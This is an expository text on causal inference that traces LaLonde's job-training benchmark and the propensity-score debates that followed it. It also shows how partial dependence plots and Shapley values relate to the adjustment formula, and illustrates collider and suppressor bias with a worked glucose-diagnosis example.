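A failure of overlap is hard to see in a regression. A line fitted mostly to men with steady jobs will still produce a prediction for a man who hasn't worked in two years, and the output won't show that there are no data there. Weighting makes the problem visible. To estimate the effect on the treated, the analyst gives each untreated person a weight of e/(1 − e), where e is the propensity score. The weight is 1 for a score of 0.5 but 49 for a score of 0.98, so a few untreated people with high scores can determine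 the whole estimate.

The usual remedy is trimming, or dropping people whose scores fall where one group is missing or scarce. The estimate is then of the effect among those who remain, which may differ from the effect among everyone.

### LaLonde's test

In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether adjusting non-experimental data could reproduce the result of an experiment. The experiment was the National Supported Work Demonstration, which in the mid-1970s gave 9 to 18 months of guaranteed work to Americans with very poor job prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. The programme chose participants by lottery from qualified applicants. LaLonde's sample of men had 297 trainees and 425 controls. In 1978, after the programme, the trainees earned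 on average $886 more than the controls, in 1982 dollars. The standard error was $476, so the experimental benchmark was quite imprecise.

LaLonde then replaced the controls with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID, about 2,500 men) and the Current Population Survey (CPS, about 16,000). In 1975 the trainees had earned about $3,100 on average, compared with $19,100 for the PSID men and $13,700 for the CPS men. Only 17% of trainees were married, compared with 87% and 71%.

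| Variables in the regression | Randomised controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Age, schooling, race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| The same plus 1975 earnings | $802 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 |
| All recorded variables | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

Adjustment removed most of the gap, and much of that reduction came from adjusting for earlier earnings. But an analyst with only the survey data would still have concluded that the programme lowered men's earnings. LaLonde also tried models that allow for hidden confounders by assuming how the unmeasured factors are distributed. Their estimates were somewhat closer to the experimental result on the whole, but varied widely.

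The "recorded variables" in the bottom row include employment in 1976, a flaw that applying the backdoor criterion would have revealed. Some participants had already entered the experiment by then, so the programme could have affected this variable. Calónico and Smith (2015) left it out for that reason when they reconstructed the lost data on the women in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*.

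The same mistake may explain LaLonde's most troubling result. One small group of PSID women closely resembled the female trainees, and their earnings before the programme differed by only about $100. The group was an excellent comparison by the usual checks, but it gave an effect of $2,915, compared with $861 in the experiment. LaLonde had selected these women partly for being out of work in 1976, after the experiment began. Calónico and Smith refused to use the group because this amounts to selecting on an outcome. It picks out women who would later earn little, and their 1979 earnings averaged $1,602, compared with $3,819 for the randomised controls.

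### A close match and the dispute over it

LaLonde's regressions included men from surveys who were very different from the trainees. Dehejia and Wahba (1999) dropped these men in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*. They also required two years of earnings data from before the programme instead of one, which reduced the experimental sample to 185 trainees and 260 controls and raised the benchmark to $1,794.

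They estimated propensity scores and discarded every survey man whose score was below the lowest score among the trainees. This removed 12,611 CPS men and 1,333 PSID men. They then compared trainees with the remaining men in two ways, by grouping people with similar scores and by matching each trainee to the survey man with the nearest score.

| Method | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −$15,205 | −$8,498 |
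| Regression on everyone | $731 | $972 |
| Grouping by propensity score | $1,608 | $1,713 |
| Matching on propensity score | $1,691 | $1,582 |

The last four figures are close to $1,794, but their standard errors run from about $1,070 to $2,210, so the methods could easily have missed by $1,000. Overlap was also still thin. In the PSID comparison, more than half the trainees had scores above 0.8, but only seven survey men did. When Dehejia and Wahba left out 1974 earnings, grouping the PSID men by score gave an estimate of −$869.

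Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that the estimates depended heavily on which variables went into the score and which trainees went into the sample. The sample was unusual. Calónico and Smith report that it included men who had earned nothing in the second year before the experiment regardless of when they entered, but included men who had earned anything that year only if they entered between January and April 1976. As a result, 71% of the trainees had been without work in 1974.

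Dehejia (2005) replied in *Practical propensity score matching* that Smith and Todd had reused propensity models built for other samples. When Dehejia chose a new model for each sample, balancing the groups' characteristics without looking at the outcomes, matching gave estimates of $880 and $863 for LaLonde's original men, against the benchmark of $886. When Dehejia swapped in the models chosen for the other samples, the estimates for those men ranged from −$1,419 to $247. The same swap gave estimates of $1,283 to $1,991 for the 1999 sample. Dehejia concluded that a careful researcher would trust the method for the 1999 sample and reject it for LaLonde's.

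That concedes much of Smith and Todd's point. The remaining dispute is whether the 1999 result shows what adjustment can do with two years of past earnings, or only what it did for one unusual group of men.

### Four decades later

Imbens and Xu (2024) reran the test with modern estimators, including double machine learning, in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, a review published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2025. On the 1999 sample with all the CPS men, every method gave a positive effect, and several came close to the experimental estimate of $1,794.

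They then enforced overlap. They dropped 21 trainees who had no comparable CPS men and matched the other 164 one to one. The benchmark for this trimmed sample was $1,911, and the estimates clustered around it. Even the plain difference in average earnings, which had been −$8,497, became $1,483. Discarding nearly all the survey men costs less precision than one might expect, because the small number of trainees limits precision anyway. Going from about 16,000 comparison men to 185 raises the standard error by about 40% if earnings vary equally in both groups. (Imbens and Xu put the figure at 30%.)

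The results were different when the PSID men were the comparison group. Before trimming, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. Trimming to improve overlap brought them closer together, but all were then negative, while the benchmark for the remaining trainees was $306. The standard errors were too large to rule out chance. With LaLonde's original men, most estimates were negative whichever survey supplied the comparison group.

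Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates an effect that must be zero. They used earnings in 1975, before the training, as the target and adjusted for the remaining variables. Estimates using the randomised controls were near zero. Estimates using either survey were large and negative with every method, and they remained statistically significant after trimming. So trainees and survey men with the same age, schooling, race, marital status and 1974 work record still differed in their earnings before the training.

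This failure doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, because they adjust for 1975 earnings, which may capture whatever made the groups differ. But the groups may also have differed in something no survey recorded, such as perseverance, that continued to affect earnings in 1978. Imbens and Xu think the close match in the CPS data may have given researchers false confidence.

The adjusted and experimental estimates also matched only on average. Separate estimates for trainees with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the untrimmed CPS data. Trimming narrowed the CPS range to −$2,877 to $5,758. Many importance scores require the effect for a particular kind of person, which is harder to estimate than the average effect LaLonde studied.

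Adjustment has done better in other cases. For the women, Calónico and Smith found that a simple regression that included earlier earnings had biases below $200 with either of two PSID comparison groups. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a study of how lottery prizes affect winners' later earnings. The study had six years of earlier earnings to adjust for and passed its placebo tests.

### More people and more variables

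Most reanalyses of LaLonde's data use only about ten variables, according to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025). In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether richer data would solve the problem, using 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook with more than 5,000 features describing each user. Facebook's systems choose who sees an ad, and adjustment has to correct for that choice. The researchers estimated each ad's lift, the percentage by which it raised an outcome, at three stages on the way to a purchase. Median lifts were 83%, 58% and 24% with double machine learning, and 173%, 176% and 64% with propensity score matching. The two methods often differed by a factor of two or three on the same data, and Gordon and colleagues concluded that neither could reliably recover the experimental effects.

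Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, made a cleaner comparison. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. The experimental and observational samples covered the same two weeks, had the same measurements and overlapped well. For a general measure of device performance, careful adjustment recovered the experimental effect. For the outcome the feature was designed to change, the best adjusted estimate was a 54% fall, compared with 43% in the experiment.

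Adjustment worked for the first outcome, but this depended on tuning the machine-learning models to the data. When Young and Dillon skipped tuning, the doubly robust estimates could be as biased as the unadjusted differences. The failure on the second outcome was harder to fix. The measured variables explained almost none of the variation in that outcome, which suggests that important confounders were missing.

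### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Without an experiment, analysts can ask how much an unmeasured confounder would change the answer. In a linear model, leaving out a variable U shifts the estimate by

bias = γ × δ

where γ is the effect of U on the target and δ is the difference in U between treated and untreated people with the same W. Suppose perseverance adds $3,000 a year to earnings, and 40% of trainees have it compared with 90% of otherwise similar survey men. The bias is $3,000 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −$1,500, enough to turn a true gain of $886 into an apparent loss of $614.

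γ and δ are unknown for an unmeasured variable, so a sensitivity analysis calculates how large they would have to be to reduce the estimate to zero. It often compares the result with the strongest measured confounder. Young and Dillon's 54% estimate easily passed this test, because a confounder as strong as any they had measured couldn't plausibly have erased so large an effect. The estimate was still 11 percentage points too high. They recommend also testing whether confounding could reduce an estimate to other values that matter for the decision, such as the effect at which a treatment would just cover its cost.

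### What a gap or a match can reveal

A gap between adjusted and experimental results measures the total error, and hidden confounding is only one possible source. *New Findings from Within-Study Comparisons* (2010) describes a comparison in which the two groups also lived in different places and took different tests at different times. Smith and Todd note similar problems in LaLonde's data, where the trainees and survey men lived in different local labour markets and the sources measured earnings differently. Calónico and Smith describe a more direct check that compares the randomised controls with the survey group. Neither received the training, so any difference that remains after adjustment is bias, though the check doesn't identify the source of that bias. The case for a hidden confounder is strongest when the samples were measured at the same time and in the same way, they overlap well,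 and several flexible methods still give the wrong answer, as with the Windows feature.

A match with the experimental benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, and with standard errors above $1,000 an estimate can land near the benchmark by luck. Researchers who work on LaLonde's data also know the benchmark in advance. Chou et al. (2026) tested an AI agent on these data in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, and they point out that they must rule out the agent simply reproducing $1,794 from its training data.

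Success in one dataset also doesn't guarantee success in another. For the same programme in the same years, how well adjustment worked differed between men and women, and between CPS and PSID comparisons. Imbens and Xu therefore advise starting with how people were selected for treatment. Adjustment is most credible when researchers understand that process and have measured the factors that drove it.

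## House prices and car mileage: a common plot that computes the same formula

The regression method from the job-training case sets one entry to the same value in every record, runs the altered records through a fitted model and averages the predictions. Machine-learning researchers do the same to explain their models, usually without a causal question in mind. They repeat the calculation for different values of the entry and graph the averages. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced this graph, the partial dependence plot, in 2001 to show how a complicated model's predictions vary with one feature. Joshua Loftus, a statistician at the London School of Economics, says Friedman's paper has been cited more than 26,000 times.

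### How the plot works

Let f(s, w) be the model's prediction for a record with value s of the feature S and values w of all the other features. With n records, the height of the plot at s is

PD(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(s, Wᵢ)

To plot the risk of a disease against age, an analyst enters age 20 in everyone's record, leaves the other entries alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 30, 40 and so on. With plenty of data, the average approaches Σ_w f(s, w) P(w). If the model predicts well, f(s, w) is close to E[Y | s, w], so

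PD(s) ≈ Σ_w E[Y | s, w] P(w)

This is the adjustment formula, with all the other features as the adjustment set. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, call the match a "curious coincidence", because Friedman chose the weights P(w) for a different reason. If the model is a function of s plus a function of w, these weights make the plot recover the function of s, apart from a constant. Averaging over P(w | s) would mix in the function of w.

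Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for reading the curve as the effect of setting S. The model must predict well, the analyst must know enough about the causal graph to show that the other features satisfy the backdoor criterion, and the plot must suit the question. The causal knowledge is the hardest to get. People who build predictive models include any feature that improves the predictions, and the plotting software then adjusts for all of them, including mediators.

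### Air pollution and house prices

Zhao and Hastie's first example uses data on 506 areas of Boston. Harrison and Rubinfeld published the data in 1978 in a study estimating how much people would pay for clean air. The target is the median house value in each area, and S is the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The other features include the crime rate, the number of rooms, the distance to employment centres, the pupil–teacher ratio and the percentage of lower-class residents.

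In the assumed graph, these features may affect both pollution and prices, but pollution affects none of them, and they block every backdoor path. Zhao and Hastie fitted a random forest, a gradient boosting model and Bayesian additive regression trees. In all three models' plots, prices barely change with pollution until it reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they drop. Harrison and Rubinfeld had assumed a smooth relationship in their theory.

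An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows a separate curve for each area instead of only the average. The random forest's curves all drop at about the same pollution level and have similar shapes, so the model's response to pollution hardly depends on the other features.

The drop may still not be an effect of pollution. Zhao and Hastie say it could come from leftover confounding, or pollution could be a proxy for something else. The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three combine decision trees, whose predictions change in steps. The graph may also be wrong. If dirty air drives richer residents away, the percentage of lower-class residents is a mediator, and the curve leaves out that part of pollution's effect.

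### When a mediator is among the inputs

In the same data, the effect of distance from the employment centres on house prices clearly passes through other features. Houses farther from the centres tend to cost more. Zhao and Hastie treat this rise as the total effect of distance, assuming that none of the other recorded variables influences where an area is. The partial dependence plot slopes the other way. Between two areas with the same crime rate and other attributes, the model predicts higher prices in the one closer to the centres, though the difference is substantial only at very short distances.

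The two slopes can both be right. Suppose each extra kilometre from the centre lowers the crime rate by 2 points, each point of crime lowers the price by $1,500, and the longer commute lowers the price by $1,000 per kilometre. Moving a house 1 km further out then changes its price by −$1,000 + 2 × $1,500 = +$2,000. A plot from a model with both distance and crime as inputs falls by $1,000 per kilometre, because it keeps each area's crime rate as recorded. It shows the direct effect of distance, the part that doesn't pass through crime.

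Reading the curve as a direct effect also requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator, crime, and house prices. If the quality of local government is unmeasured and affects both, crime is a collider on the path distance → crime ← government → price. Holding crime fixed opens this path, and the curve mixes the direct effect with a spurious association.

Coefficients in ordinary regressions have the same ambiguity when a mediator is among the inputs. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) derives a general condition under which these coefficients still have a causal meaning. It also shows that the effect along a chosen pathway can sometimes be calculated even when hidden confounding makes the total effect impossible to calculate.

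### Two features of a car

Zhao and Hastie's second dataset covers 398 car models from 1970 to 1982, with fuel economy in miles per gallon as the target. They plot two features at opposite ends of the causal graph.

A car's acceleration depends on its weight, horsepower and engine size, and affects none of them. The other features can therefore serve as the adjustment set, and the plot shows acceleration's total effect on mileage. Cars that accelerate slowly go further on a gallon, but most of this association disappears after adjustment. The remaining effect is small, and its curve rises in some models and falls in others, so the data don't determine the effect's direction. It's also unclear how an engineer would set the acceleration without altering the weight or the engine, though changing the gearing might work.

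The country of origin comes before everything else in the graph, so its total effect is the unadjusted difference between the groups. Japanese cars have the best fuel economy, followed by European and then American cars. But American engines in these data have more than twice the average displacement of the others, and engine size is one of the model's inputs. When Zhao and Hastie changed only the origin in each record, the model predicted slightly better fuel economy for Japanese cars than for European ones, and slightly worse for American cars. Most of the American disadvantage therefore seems to come from building larger cars and engines.

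Zhao and Hastie warn that such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Explaining a model and explaining the world

So far the target has been a fact about the world, such as the price of a house, but most people who draw these plots want to know how their model behaves. *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables...”* (Zhao, 2024) distinguishes "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". Explaining a machine is much easier because a program calculates its output only from its inputs, so no hidden confounder can affect both an input and the output.

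The answers can differ in ways that matter. Zhao and Hastie describe a 2015 model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Entering "asthma" in a patient's record lowers the model's prediction, but giving these patients less care because of it would have endangered them.

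*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which changing a model's input also shows whether that feature directly causes the target in the world. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, nothing relevant can be unmeasured, and no input can be a consequence of the target. Under these conditions, changing an input alters the prediction on average only if that feature is a direct cause of the target. Changing a direct cause also alters the prediction on average, unless its positive and negative effects cancel.

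When some causes are unmeasured, a feature that has no effect on the target can pass the test. Suppose a feature A affects an input B, and a hidden variable affects both B and the target. Because B is a collider, A helps predict the target once B is known. Cheng and colleagues note that an analyst can catch this error because A on its own is independent of the target. Other hidden structures create false causes that this kind of check cannot remove.

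### Which values should the other inputs take?

The same distinction underlies a dispute about Shapley values for a model's predictions. To calculate the contribution of some inputs, the analyst has to fill in the rest. In the 2017 paper that introduced the SHAP software, Lundberg and Lee proposed drawing the missing inputs from P(w | s), their distribution among records that match the known inputs. That distribution is hard to estimate, so their software used the overall distribution P(w) as an approximation.

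Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was correct and the theory was wrong. They distinguish a true feature, such as a person's actual income, from the number that someone types into the program. The true features may affect one another in any way, but only the typed numbers cause the output, and changing one typed number doesn't change another.

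The backdoor criterion then gives the answer. Any backdoor path from one input to the output runs back to the true features and reaches the output through another input:

input 1 ← true feature 1 ⋯ true feature 2 → input 2 → output

Holding input 2 fixed blocks the path, and input 1 doesn't affect input 2. The remaining inputs are therefore always a valid adjustment set, and

E[output | do(S = s)] = Σ_w f(s, w) P(w)

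Calculating this quantity doesn't require knowing the causal graph of the real world. It is also the height of a partial dependence plot, where S can contain several inputs, so the resulting Shapley values are averages of differences between such heights.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a program that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. For a record where both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves a difference of ½ to divide between the two inputs.

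| Missing input drawn from | Nothing known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records, P(w given s) | ½ | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| All records, P(w) | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Drawing from matching records gives half the credit to an input the program never uses. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) objects more generally that this method turns correlations between features into causal effects that don't exist.

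Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods on linear models, where drawing from all records gave much smaller errors. This doesn't settle the dispute, because they defined the correct credit for an input as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what drawing from all records gives by definition in a linear model.

The main objection is that people rarely ask what would happen if someone typed in a different number. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that changing one feature in the world may change others, and that drawing from all records leaves out these indirect effects. A genetic marker that acts only through other inputs would get no credit.

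In their example, the season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects how many people rent bicycles. The model uses only the temperature; suppose it predicts 50 extra rentals per degree. The average temperature is 10°C over the year, 5°C in winter and 12°C in autumn. On a day at 13°C, the prediction is 150 above average. Janzing's method attributes all 150 to temperature and none to season, whether the day is in winter or autumn. But 13°C is unusually warm for winter. In an explanation that sets the season first, winter lowers the expected number by 250 and the warm day raises it by 400. In autumn, the season adds 100 and the temperature adds 50.

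Drawing from matching records wouldn't fix this in general, because although it credits the season here, it would also credit any variable merely correlated with temperature. Heskes and colleagues instead place the features in a causal graph, an approach discussed in the customer-retention case.

Janzing's argument is correct for a program's inputs but, as the objection says, not for features in the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) similarly concludes that the choice of method depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. Replacing the top-ranked features with their average values lowered the predicted risk faster when the ranking was based on all records. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model that ranking's scores equal the change each replacement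 makes. The test also measures predicted risk, and changing an entry on the form needn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

In Chen and colleagues' second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Drawing from matching records spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than drawing from all records. This helps in choosing which genes to test in the laboratory, but the scores don't measure the effect of changing a gene. Part of the problem came from the lasso. Drawing from all records also worked better when they fitted a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes.

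### Plots that let the other features respond

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen applied the same objection to partial dependence in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023). Their method requires a structural causal model of the inputs. For each record, the analyst sets one feature to a chosen value, uses the causal model to calculate how the other inputs would respond, and feeds the altered record to the predictive model. Plotting the average prediction at each value gives a total dependence plot.

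In their main example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries Y:

F = 2P³ + noise, Y = F − P² + noise

Income ranges evenly from 0 to 1.5 in arbitrary units. Higher income raises salaries through better-funded schools but lowers them directly. Suppose a model has learned the salary equation perfectly, so that f(P, F) = F − P², where P is income and F is school funding. Setting income to p makes the average funding 2p³, so the total dependence is 2p³ − p². A partial dependence plot instead keeps the recorded funding, which averages 1.69, and shows 1.69 − p².

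| Income | Total dependence | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.56 |

Raising everyone's income from 0.5 to 1.5 would raise the average salary by 4.5, but the partial dependence plot falls by 2. The same reversal occurs in real data on proteins in human cells. When Loftus and colleagues plotted a model's predictions for one protein against the level of another, the total dependence rose while the partial dependence fell.

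They also prove that a partial dependence plot always shows what they call natural direct dependence. To calculate this dependence, the analyst sets S and then resets everything that S affects to its recorded value. This leaves the original record with only S changed, which is what the partial dependence plot uses. The proof holds for any causal graph of the inputs, even a wrong one, because resetting the other features undoes any changes to them that the graph implied.

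The theorem is consistent with Zhao and Hastie's result. If S affects none of the other inputs, there is nothing to reset, so the direct and total effects are equal. But the theorem concerns only the model's output, as Loftus and colleagues stress. In their salary example, the true direct dependence on income is decreasing, but their random forest showed an increasing one, so an accurate explanation of the forest would mislead a school board about salaries.

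A total dependence plot, by contrast, is only as reliable as its causal model. When it is unclear whether income affects funding at all, Loftus and colleagues show the range between the curves from the two possible causal graphs. Their method can also plot predictions against a variable that isn't an input, such as a sensitive attribute that a company has removed from its model but that still affects the inputs. A partial dependence plot can't show this indirect effect, so it can make a discriminatory model look fair.

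### Combinations that never occur

The random forest probably went wrong because income almost determines funding in these data. Few records have the same funding but different incomes, so the forest had little data from which to learn income's direct effect. A partial dependence plot nevertheless combines every income with every level of funding, including the poorest parents with the richest schools. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give other examples of unrealistic combinations, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. They note that SHAP and scores based on shuffling a feature's values have the same problem.

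This is the lack of overlap from the job-training case, and here too the output doesn't show it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against partial dependence plots when features are highly correlated, on the grounds that the plots assume independence. This advice is too strict for causal uses. If S were independent of all the other features, there would be nothing to adjust for, and the plot would match the unadjusted averages. The method needs overlap, or a model that is correct where records are missing.

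Some models make less extreme errors than others on unfamiliar combinations of feature values. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) points out that a tree-based model's predictions for such combinations stay within the range of values it learned from real ones, so they can be wrong but not absurd.

Accumulated local effects plots, which Apley and Zhu proposed in 2020, avoid most impossible combinations. The analyst divides the range of S into narrow intervals, changes S in each record only from one end of its interval to the other, averages the resulting changes in the prediction within each interval, and adds up the averages along the range. Poor parents therefore keep the school funding that poor parents usually have. But funding still stays fixed when income changes, so with the perfect salary model this curve also falls as −p². Zhao shows that for a feature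 with two values, the method gives the textbook natural direct effect, which holds the mediators at the values they would have if S were 0. Partial dependence averages over the mediators in all the records, so it can give a different result when the effect of S depends on the mediator.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a related fix for importance scores. They predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the others don't predict, after rescaling the data so that the new values stay within the observed range. The score then measures only the information that a feature adds beyond the others.

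The plots are also easy to manipulate because they use predictions for missing combinations. In *When AI Transparency Backfires*, Huang and Hooker describe how they and a colleague altered an insurance model so that its plot looked neutral on drivers' age, while its predictions for real customers barely changed.

A simplified example shows why this is possible. Suppose 49% of an insurer's customers are young with a short driving history, 49% are old with a long one, 1% are young with a long one, and 1% are old with a short one. The insurer charges young drivers $900 and old drivers $500, so the plot for age drops by $400 from young to old. It then changes the prices for the two small groups, charging $500 to young drivers with a long history and $900 to old drivers with a short one. The plot averages over the two histories in equal shares, so it now shows $700 at both ages. Yet 98% of customers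 pay the same as before, and young drivers still pay $892 on average, compared with $508 for old drivers.

The new prices depend only on driving history, which has become a stand-in for age. The flat curve therefore correctly describes the direct effect of the age entry. Huang and Hooker advise companies and regulators to compare the model's predictions for real groups of customers, which would reveal the gap in this example.

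## A glucose test after breakfast: why the context should be set and not observed

Most of the features in the house-price and car data were possible causes of the target. In medical diagnosis, the target often causes the features, because a disease causes the test results that doctors use to detect it. Martin and Haufe built such an example, in which ordinary Shapley values mislead even when they are computed from the exact probabilities, so the problem isn't a badly fitted model.

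A doctor asks a patient to fast before a blood glucose test, but the patient eats breakfast anyway. Let Y be 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and let C be the carbohydrates in the breakfast, say in grams. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

In this invented population, 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake is normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. C, Y and U are independent, so what a patient eats for breakfast that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes. The graph is therefore C → G ← Y.

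### A big breakfast that seems to rule out diabetes

To calculate the probability of diabetes from both measurements, we first subtract the baseline and the contribution of breakfast from the reading. The remainder, r = G − 85 − 0.4C, averages 0 in healthy patients and 40 in diabetic ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of diabetes equal the log odds in the whole population plus the log of the ratio between the two normal densities at r:

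log odds = ln(0.15/0.85) + [r² − (r − 40)²]/200

= −1.73 + 0.4r − 8

= 0.4(G − 0.4C − 109.3)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log odds into a probability. With the constant rounded as in the paper,

P(Y = 1 | G, C) ≈ σ(0.4(G − 0.4C − 109))

The next table applies the unrounded formula to three patients who all have a reading of 130.

| Carbohydrates | Average reading if healthy | Average reading if diabetic | Probability of diabetes |
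|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97 | 137 | 0.970 |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 0.208 |
| 90 | 121 | 161 | 0.002 |

A doctor who knew the reading but not the breakfast would put the probability at 0.177. Differences in breakfast then add noise that doubles the variance of the reading within each group from 100 to 200, and the formula becomes σ(0.2(G − 137.7)).

The ordinary Shapley value attributes these differences to breakfast. Without context, C is uninformative, so I_∅(C) = 0. For the patient who ate 90 grams, I_G(C) = 0.002 − 0.177 = −0.175, and the Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.175) = −0.088. For the patient who ate 30 grams, it is +0.396. On a chart of these scores, large breakfasts are associated with a lower chance of diabetes, so a reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect against the disease.

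### Collider bias and suppressor variables

The probabilities are correct. A reading of 130 is high for a healthy patient who ate little, but a large breakfast accounts for most of the rise even if the patient doesn't have diabetes. G is a collider, and holding it fixed links its two causes, just as the witness's report linked the two coin tosses. Statisticians call this association collider bias.

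The same bias affected early research on COVID-19, according to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*. People with severe disease and healthcare workers were both much more likely than others to get tested. Among those tested, healthcare workers therefore had severe disease less often than everyone else, which made their job look protective. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* adds that researchers usually try to deal with confounding but seldom address colliders.

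Psychologists and education researchers call the breakfast pattern suppression. A classical suppressor, which Paul Horst described in 1941, has no association with the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case. One instrument records a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second measurement from the first recovers the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two measurements look equally important, although x₂ contains none of the signal.

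The term G − 0.4C in the breakfast formula performs the same subtraction, which makes the diagnosis more accurate. Suppose the doctor diagnoses diabetes whenever its probability exceeds one half. If the doctor knows only the glucose reading, this rule misses 21% of diabetic patients and misclassifies 5.0% of all patients. If the doctor also knows the carbohydrate figure, it misses 6% and misclassifies 1.5%.

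Kim (2019) argues in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* that whether to include a suppressor depends on the purpose. Kim shows that classical suppressors have the same causal structure as instrumental variables, which affect a treatment and are connected with the outcome only through it. Textbooks on psychological measurement recommend including suppressors because they improve prediction. Researchers who estimate causal effects leave instruments out of the adjustment set, partly because adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment makes the estimate less precise, as the variance formula in the drug case shows.

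Martin and Haufe use a broader definition, under which a feature is a suppressor if any path with a collider connects it to the target, even when the feature is also informative by itself. (Their text describes collider bias as coming from holding fixed a collider "or its ancestors", which should be its descendants.)

An importance score that credits suppressors can lead a reader to believe a false association, as with breakfast. A doctor who knows that the variable has nothing to do with the disease may instead wrongly distrust the model, a danger that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes.

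Methods other than Shapley values have this problem too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) summarises work in which various popular methods systematically gave importance to suppressors. For Shapley values, the result may depend on the quantity put into the formula. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found one version that gave a suppressor no credit, but Martin and Haufe attribute this to the particular example and approximation. Filling in missing inputs from all records, which Janzing and colleagues recommend for explaining a program, wouldn't solve the problem in the breakfast example either, because a good diagnostic program uses the carbohydrate figure and a faithful account of the program has to give it credit.

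### Setting the context

To avoid collider bias, Martin and Haufe observe the feature under study but set its context, and measure importance as

I_do(S)(X) = E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

For carbohydrates in the context of glucose, imagine a nurse who writes 130 on every patient's chart, whatever the meter shows. The number on the chart no longer depends on breakfast or on diabetes, so it needs no explanation. Learning that a patient ate 90 grams then reveals nothing about diabetes:

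I_do(G)(C) = E[Y | C, do(G = 130)] − E[Y | do(G = 130)] = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0

To measure the importance of glucose in the context of carbohydrates, the clinic serves every patient the same breakfast and then measures their glucose. No arrow points into C, so setting C gives the same probabilities as observing it. With a 30-gram breakfast, a reading of 130 raises the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.970, so I_do(C)(G) = 0.820. With a 90-gram breakfast, the same reading lowers the probability from 0.15 to 0.002, so I_do(C)(G) = −0.148.

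The cc-Shapley value ("cc" for causal context) averages these quantities with the usual Shapley weights:

φ_cc(X) = Σ_S w(S) · I_do(S)(X)

For the empty context, I_∅(G) = 0.177 − 0.15 = 0.027. Giving each context half the weight produces these scores for two patients with a reading of 130:

| Score | 30 grams | 90 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates, ordinary Shapley | +0.396 | −0.088 |
| Carbohydrates, cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
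| Glucose, either method | +0.424 | −0.060 |

The carbohydrate figure still affects the scores, but only through glucose. Without the carbohydrate figure, both patients' glucose readings would get the same score of 0.027. Once the doctor knows what they ate, the reading is strong evidence of diabetes in one patient and strong evidence against it in the other. Each extra point of glucose then shifts the log odds by 0.4, compared with 0.2 when breakfast is unknown.

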